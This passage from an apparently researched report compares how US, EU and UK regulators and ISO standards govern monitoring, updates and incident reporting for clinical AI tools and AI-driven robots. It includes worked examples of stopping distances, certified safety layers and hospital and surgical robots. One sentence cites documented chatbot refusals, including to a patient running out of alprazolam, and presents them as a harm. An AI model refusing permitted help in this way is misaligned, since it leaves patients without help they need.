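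The FDA has suggested a similar trade before. According to Lenz, its guidance already allows data collected after release to settle some remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but the agency has been reluctant to rely on this. A pilot called TEMPO now goes further. MedTech Dive reports that it exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use, and that one participant offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent. Evidence on how quickly these companies find and correct errors would help the FDA decide whether to extend the approach.

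### Who should monitor and who should answer for errors

The FDA asked how to divide monitoring among makers, clinicians, hospitals and professional bodies. Its discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible, arguing that they are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ATA Action, a telehealth lobbying group, also called for manufacturer accountability, along with PCCPs and joint federal and state schemes for trying out new tools. In a letter about an earlier FDA consultation, the American Hospital Association (AHA) argued that existing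 device rules do not yet fully account for bias, hallucinations and drift.

In that earlier consultation, which covered all AI devices, device companies by contrast opposed universal monitoring requirements and asked the FDA to use its existing quality rules, with duties that depend on risk. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* names the trade association AdvaMed among them. According to MedTech Dive, patients called for stronger reporting after release.

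The industry's argument is partly right, because a fixed rule, such as a monthly review of 1,000 outputs, could be wasteful for a tool that recommends skin cream and inadequate for one that adjusts insulin. But under the existing quality rules alone, a device could drift without a design change to trigger a test, which is the gap Lenz identifies.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two measures of risk but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It argues that without these, companies could classify similar products differently or design products to fall just below a category boundary. The Chamber also wants the FDA to decide whether a function is a device before assessing its risk, and it objects to treating every tool for patients as higher risk. A tool that suggests questions for a patient's next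 appointment is much less dangerous than one that tells the patient to change their medication today.

Lawyers who advise device companies mostly point to questions the FDA has left open. Covington notes that the paper does not say which generative AI functions are devices, or how the risk scheme relates to the three existing device classes. Lenz argues that the FDA should first explain how manufacturers should write design requirements for products whose outputs vary, since those requirements determine the passing criteria for every later test.

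The dispute combines two questions that can have different answers. One is who can find an error. A model's maker can compare results across hospitals and rerun its benchmarks, but it may not see a patient's later test results or know that a hospital has changed how it stores records. A hospital can see both, but it can't inspect the model. If either one did all the monitoring, it would miss some failures.

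Healthcare providers have a stronger case that the maker should pay for monitoring and be responsible for harm when the product itself is at fault. An individual doctor can't test a model on thousands of cases or undo an update. Their case is weaker when the hospital causes the fault, for example by connecting the device to the wrong set of records. A reasonable division would require the maker to run benchmarks, investigate failures and warn every customer, and the hospital to review a local sample and report what it finds. Small clinics would need help with their share, since few have the staff to grade outputs.

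Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that large academic hospitals already examine their AI tools closely. She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but in her experience they don't always do so.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts more explicit monitoring duties on makers than US law does. Every maker must have a written plan and a system for collecting and analysing data on its device throughout the device's life. It must report serious incidents within 15 days, within 10 days if someone has died or unexpectedly suffered a serious decline in health, and within 2 days if there is a serious threat to public health.

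Makers must also report a trend to the authorities if less serious incidents become significantly more frequent or severe in a way that could change the balance of benefits and risks. The plan must explain how the maker will identify such an increase. One way is to run a CUSUM on complaints or reviewed errors, but the maker also needs to know how often hospitals use the device. Otherwise, a rise in complaints may just reflect a rise in use.

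Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions generally falls into class IIa or above, so an independent body must assess it. Software that only stores or retrieves records is usually not a medical device. A language model that summarises a record for a treatment decision is harder to classify, because what it leaves out can influence the decision.

The EU's AI Act treats AI devices that need an independent assessment as high-risk, and will add duties for their makers and the hospitals that use them. Makers must actively collect and analyse data on how the AI performs, and can combine this with the monitoring they already do under device law. Hospitals must monitor the system according to the maker's instructions, tell the maker about risks and, if they control the system's automatic logs, keep them for at least six months. The Act also allows a maker to change a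 system without a new assessment if the first assessment covered the change, much like a PCCP.

As of December 2026, these high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2027, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 August 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed revising the device rules so that most of the Act's high-risk requirements would not apply directly to medical devices. A hospital buying a device now should therefore ask for logs and monitoring instructions in the contract instead of relying on the Act.

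### The United Kingdom

Manufacturers that sell medical devices in Great Britain have had stronger monitoring duties since 16 June 2025. They must collect data on each device under a written plan and report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), generally within 15 days, as in the EU. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

AI scribes are more likely to count as medical devices in England than in the US. NHS England's April 2025 guidance treats software that uses generative AI to summarise speech as likely to be a medical device, and distinguishes it from software that only transcribes. The maker of a scribe that summarises would have to monitor it after release and report serious incidents, but might have no such duties for the same product in the US. The guidance also tells NHS organisations to monitor these tools themselves.

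The MHRA is still reforming its rules. Its AI Airlock programme lets companies work through regulatory problems with the agency, including how to monitor AI devices in use. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. In its call for evidence, the commission asked how to detect problems quickly after release, and how to divide responsibility among regulators, companies, healthcare organisations and individuals.

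## What robotic deployments require and how this differs from clinics

Medical device law applies to a product because of its medical purpose, while robot safety rules apply because a machine can hit, crush or cut someone. Robot safety rules therefore control how a robot moves much more closely than how it selects its actions, so a robot that gently hands someone the wrong bottle may comply with all of them.

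### Standards for different kinds of robot

Most of the detailed requirements are in technical standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

| Standard | Covers | Leaves out | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and the applications built around them | Medical and healthcare robots, and service robots in places open to the public | New edition in 2025 |
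| ISO 13482 | Service robots for personal and commercial use, including physical contact with people | Industrial and medical applications | 2014 edition; its replacement was a final draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 13849-1 | Design of the control-system parts that perform safety functions | How reliable a particular machine's safety functions must be | Current edition from 2023 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance, such as humanoids | Homes, hospitals and other non-industrial places | Committee draft in June 2026 |

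Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the robot alone, which ISO (2025) treats as an incomplete machine. Part 2 covers the finished application, as Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) explains. The split makes sense because the same arm is more dangerous holding a blade than holding a foam pad.

The 2025 edition is the first major revision since 2011. According to The Robot Report, it absorbs a separate document on robots that work alongside people. *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety* notes that the edition also sorts robots into classes, each with its own requirements and tests for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly.

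ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of a safety function, such as an emergency stop, from level a to level e. Level d, which is common for industrial robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If a factory ran 100 robots day and night, a given safety function would fail dangerously on average less than once a year across all of them. A failure would hurt someone only if they needed the function before staff found the fault.

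ISO (2023) does not set the level for a given machine. Designers take it from the standard for that type of machine or, as the German accident insurers' association DGUV explains, can work it out with a method in an annex. The method is based on how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the danger and whether they could avoid it.

No existing standard fully covers humanoid robots. The British standards body BSI points out that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap by covering robots that, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power".

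The working group began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a participating company. A finished standard is therefore unlikely before mid-2028. Until then, makers of factory humanoids must justify their designs using more general rules.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. Robots lawfully placed on the market before that date can stay on sale. The regulation sets general safety requirements and leaves the technical detail to voluntary standards. If a maker follows a standard listed by the European Commission, it is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. As of April 2026, the Commission had not published its first list under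 the new regulation, according to the *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) of its machinery expert group.

Some of the requirements concern control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that operate with varying autonomy. These systems must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and must record data on safety decisions made by software and store it for a year. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time.

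All machinery the regulation covers must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely. It must also keep a five-year log of the safety software uploaded after sale. Most providers of hosted language models disclose less than this about their versions. But a hosted model that only plans the robot's work and performs no safety function could change without the log recording it.

Safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. The European Parliament and Council justify this in the law's preamble by citing these systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data. The maker of a conventional device that detects people can instead declare that it complies, if the maker fully applies listed standards that cover all the relevant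 requirements.

It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stops learning before release. The certification firm Cristal Standards (2025) notes that the regulation does not define the term and that most deployed models stop learning before release. The preamble exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A model with fixed weights no longer learns, but it is hard to describe a neural network as programmed only to execute certain functions. It also remains opaque and dependent on its training data. A maker can avoid the uncertainty by seeking independent approval anyway or by keeping the learned model out of the safety functions.

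The rules on monitoring are still incomplete. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed machinery from the direct scope of most of the AI Act's high-risk duties. The Commission must add corresponding duties to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the text, which includes the AI Act's articles on monitoring products after release and reporting serious incidents.

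Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani (2026), officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, criticise this delay in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague and does not brake, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The Machinery Regulation's one-year record could help, but only if the forklift's AI counts as self-evolving. Even then, the record exists only to show a national authority that the machine complies, so the driver's safety representative might never see it.

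Industry welcomed the change. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates that avoiding assessments under two laws will save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, is more neutral. It stresses that the existing safety requirements still apply, but that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

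The delay affects monitoring more than design. The regulation already restricts how a learned control system may behave, but it requires makers to test samples of machines on the market only "when deemed appropriate" and to keep a register of complaints only "if necessary".

### The certified safety layer

A robot that runs on a learned model usually also has a much simpler system that limits its speed, force and distance from people. A typical arrangement works like this:

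1. The learned model computes a set of movements.
2. The robot's ordinary controller turns them into motor commands.
3. A separate safety controller measures the joints' speed and position, and laser scanners measure how close anyone is.
4. If a measurement crosses a limit, the safety controller slows the robot or stops it, whatever the model has commanded.

The safety controller follows a few fixed rules, such as "no faster than 0.25 metres a second when someone is within two metres". Engineers can test such rules thoroughly and calculate the controller's reliability from the known failure rates of its parts. Many designs use two channels that check each other, so that the robot stops if one part breaks.

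A language-model monitor rarely qualifies as this layer, mainly because nobody can show that it is reliable enough. If someone walks into a robot's path once an hour and the monitor overlooks one person in 200, there are 0.005 dangerous misses an hour, which is 5,000 times the limit for performance level d. The comparison is rough because performance levels measure equipment faults, not mistakes in judgement.

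Testing can't easily show that a robot's dangerous failures are rare enough. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million hours takes three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 100 robots running day and night would need almost three and a half years, and the test would have to start again after each change to the model.

A hosted model also depends on a network. The Machinery Regulation requires that a lost connection not create a hazard, so a robot that relied on a remote model to detect people would have to stop whenever the connection failed. The model's response time varies, but the safety layer needs a guaranteed maximum.

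Safety components can still be learned. A small vision model that runs on the robot and only detects people could have a fixed response time and be independently assessed. A language-model monitor can also supplement the certified layer by requesting stops that the layer would not have made. It must not be able to loosen the layer's limits, for example by raising the permitted speed when it infers that a person has left.

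### How far people and robots travel before a stop

The separation that a robot needs from a person depends on how fast they approach each other and how long the robot takes to stop:

distance covered = closing speed × (detection time + stopping time).

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres a second while its arm moves towards them at 0.4 metres a second, so the gap between them closes at 2 metres a second. If the arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop after an alarm, the two monitors compare as follows.

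| | Monitor answers in 0.1 seconds | Monitor answers in 2 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance covered before the alarm | 0.2 m | 4.0 m |
| Distance covered while stopping | 0.6 m | 0.6 m |
| Total | 0.8 m | 4.6 m |
| Floor area within that distance of a point | 2 m² | 66 m² |

The formula slightly overstates the distance because the arm slows down as it brakes. A real design would also add the arm's reach and an allowance for sensor error.

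Better brakes would barely reduce the distance required with the slow monitor, since even an arm that stopped instantly would need 4 metres. Slowing the arm to 0.1 metres a second would still require 3.9 metres, because most of the closing speed comes from the person. A monitor that usually answers in 0.1 seconds but sometimes takes 2 seconds also requires the full 4.6 metres, since the person may arrive during a slow answer.

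Both response times are realistic, judging by the robot monitors that Zhou et al. and Park et al. tested. But those monitors check for failed tasks, and neither study tested them as a way to protect people.

### Failures that the safety layer cannot detect

A robot can do serious harm without exceeding any limit on speed, force or distance. Suppose a nurse asks a robot for saline and it picks up a similar vial of potassium chloride, which can stop the heart if injected quickly. The safety layer that enforces those limits can't detect the mistake, because the arm moves exactly as it would have with the right vial. It also can't detect a robot taking the right drug to the wrong patient.

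A robot can also look normal while following an unsafe instruction. A visitor might ask a ward robot to bring water to a patient who must not drink before an operation. The robot could fetch the water, avoid everyone in the corridor and hand the cup over gently. It could recognise the danger only if it had information about the operation and could work out why that makes the water unsafe.

A slower monitor can catch these mistakes because there is more time. If the robot takes three minutes to carry a vial to a ward, a two-second check of the label against the order is fast enough. A barcode scanner would do this check more reliably than a language model. A language model is better suited to checking the request for water, because the danger depends on the patient's record and on what the request means.

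The requirement to stay within a defined task and movement space is divided in the same way. The safety layer can enforce the movement space with fixed boundaries. The task is harder to define for a robot that accepts any spoken request, so its maker may have to restrict the robot to a list of tasks, such as fetching linen and meals but never drinks or medicines.

### Clinics and robots compared

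The table compares a typical clinical language tool with a typical factory robot.

| | Clinical language tool | Factory robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of harm | Wrong or missing information leads to a bad decision | Impact, crushing, cutting or a dropped load |
| Time to act | Usually minutes to days | Tenths of a second to a few seconds |
| Safe state | A person takes over the work | Usually stopped, sometimes balancing or holding a load |
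| Who checks | A clinician reads the output, and reviewers may check a sample | The safety controller checks every movement |
| How failure becomes known | Often late, through a review, a complaint or an injury | Often at once, from a sensor, a stop or visible damage |
| How updates are approved | For devices, by the maker under its quality rules or by a regulator; for other tools, by the vendor and hospital | By the maker's risk assessment, with a new assessment after some changes |
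| How incidents are reported | Device makers must meet fixed deadlines; makers of other tools have no such duty under device law | Employers report serious workplace injuries; EU makers report unsafe machines that break the rules |

The first four differences arise because a clinician usually has time to check a clinical tool's output before an error reaches the patient. Nobody can check each movement of a robot arm before it reaches a worker, so another machine has to. No clinician reviews the answers of a chatbot that advises patients directly, which is a reason to check them automatically before showing them.

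A factory robot can often stop safely because its work can wait. Sixty unnecessary stops of 20 seconds each add up to 20 minutes of lost production. The safety layer can therefore stop the robot in any doubtful case. Too many stops may tempt staff to disable the safety layer, so the Machinery Regulation requires that protective devices not be easy to bypass.

Withholding clinical advice can cause harm. A chatbot that stayed silent whenever it was unsure would do so most often on difficult cases, where patients may need help most. The refusals that Gringras documented, including to a patient running out of alprazolam, illustrate this danger. A clinical tool therefore needs to give useful information when it can't answer, such as how to reach a nurse or when to call an ambulance. Similarly, stopping a humanoid or patient-lifting robot abruptly can cause harm.

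Robot failures tend to leave physical evidence, which makes them easier to notice than clinical omissions. A dropped part lies on the floor, and the motor records show when the grip failed. But when a robot delivers the wrong drug, the evidence is as hard to interpret as in any other medication error.

#### Why updates get different treatment

Device regulators assess a clinical model's answers, so a new model may change what they approved. Machinery law mainly covers physical hazards, and a certified layer can keep the same limits on speed and force when the model changes. The original risk assessment must also cover the software updates the maker foresees. This resembles the FDA's advance change plans but usually does not require a regulator's agreement.

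Under the Machinery Regulation, an unplanned change made after sale is a "substantial modification" if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and if it requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Whoever makes such a change must have the affected parts of the machine assessed again.

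This definition works for a new model that makes a robot arm move faster or use a blade, but not for one that makes it pick up the wrong vial more often. Because a guard would not prevent that error, the update might not count as substantial even though it made the robot more dangerous to patients. A regression suite could detect the change, but the operator would have to choose to run one.

#### Why incident reports go to different places

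A death after a faulty clinical summary can look like an isolated medical error, so device regulators collect reports from many hospitals to find patterns. The people injured by factory robots are usually workers, and employers already have to report serious workplace accidents. In the United States, for example, employers must report a death to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration within 8 hours, and an amputation or hospital admission within 24 hours.

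EU machine makers have a narrower duty. A maker that has reason to believe its machine violates the regulation must correct, withdraw or recall it, and must tell the authorities immediately if the machine also presents a risk. Unlike medical device law, the regulation sets no deadline for reporting each injury. A maker might therefore not report an accident if its machine seems to meet every requirement.

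Member states send the Commission accident data on certain types of machine every five years to help it decide which need stricter assessment. A state with a concern must raise it at once, but a five-year cycle is too slow for robots whose models change every few months. The reporting duties due in August 2028 should improve this.

### A hospital delivery robot

Suppose a wheeled robot carries medicines from a hospital pharmacy to the wards and takes spoken requests from nurses. ISO 10218 does not apply, because the robot works in healthcare and among the public. ISO 13482 is a closer fit if the robot only transports things, but it excludes medical applications. If the hospital used a humanoid instead, the draft of ISO 25785-1 would not cover it.

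In the EU, the Machinery Regulation would treat the robot as autonomous mobile machinery. In an open corridor, it must be able to detect people and obstacles. If the robot needs a remote supervisor, that person may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while they can see its surroundings directly or on a screen. The robot must keep performing its own safety functions while following these commands.

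These requirements deal with collisions and do not ensure that the right medicine arrives. A robot that only transports what a pharmacist has loaded is probably not a medical device. If its maker added a language model to read the patient's record and choose the dose, that function probably would be a medical device. Medical device law would then cover the choice of dose, and machinery law would cover the driving.

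The robot also needs more than one response to a failure. Stopping protects a person in its path, but a stopped robot may block a corridor that an emergency team needs, so the supervisor should be able to move it aside. Stopping may also delay an urgent delivery, such as an antibiotic, so a porter could be alerted to fetch the medicine if the robot has not moved for five minutes.

Hospital staff would probably report a robot's wrong delivery to the pharmacy and a collision to whoever handles workplace accidents. If one software update caused both, neither group might notice the connection. The hospital should therefore keep one log of the robot's software versions, requests, deliveries and stops.

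### A surgical robot with a language interface

A surgical robot is a medical device in both the US and the EU, so device law requires its maker to report serious incidents and to control changes to the device. ISO 10218 and ISO 13482 both exclude surgical robots, which have a separate standard, IEC 80601-2-77.

The Machinery Regulation does not apply to risks that more specific EU laws cover. But EU medical device law requires devices that are machines to meet any machinery requirements more specific than its own, so both sets of rules can apply to one robot. For example, device law might govern the evidence that the robot helps patients, while a machinery requirement might govern how its control system responds to a fault.

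Medical devices remain directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties, as Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. A factory arm with similar software would instead follow whatever requirements the Commission adds to the Machinery Regulation.

Suppose a surgeon tells a robot to advance an instrument by 15 millimetres and the language model misinterprets this as 50. If a safety controller limits the speed to 5 millimetres a second, the extra movement takes seven seconds, which may give the surgeon time to stop it. But the instrument could reach a blood vessel in the first second of that extra movement. A fixed boundary around the vessel would help if the vessel's exact position were known, but it can shift as the patient breathes.

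A better safeguard is for the robot to repeat the command and wait for confirmation before it moves. A two-second delay is acceptable then because the instrument is still. The same delay would be far too long for detecting contact with a vessel during the movement, which requires a fast force sensor and a simple stop.

The right response to a failure depends on what the surgical instrument is doing. Holding still may be safe while the instrument is clear of tissue, but a clamp that releases when the power fails could start a serious bleed. The maker has to test failures at each stage of the operation, and the surgical team needs to have practised finishing by hand.
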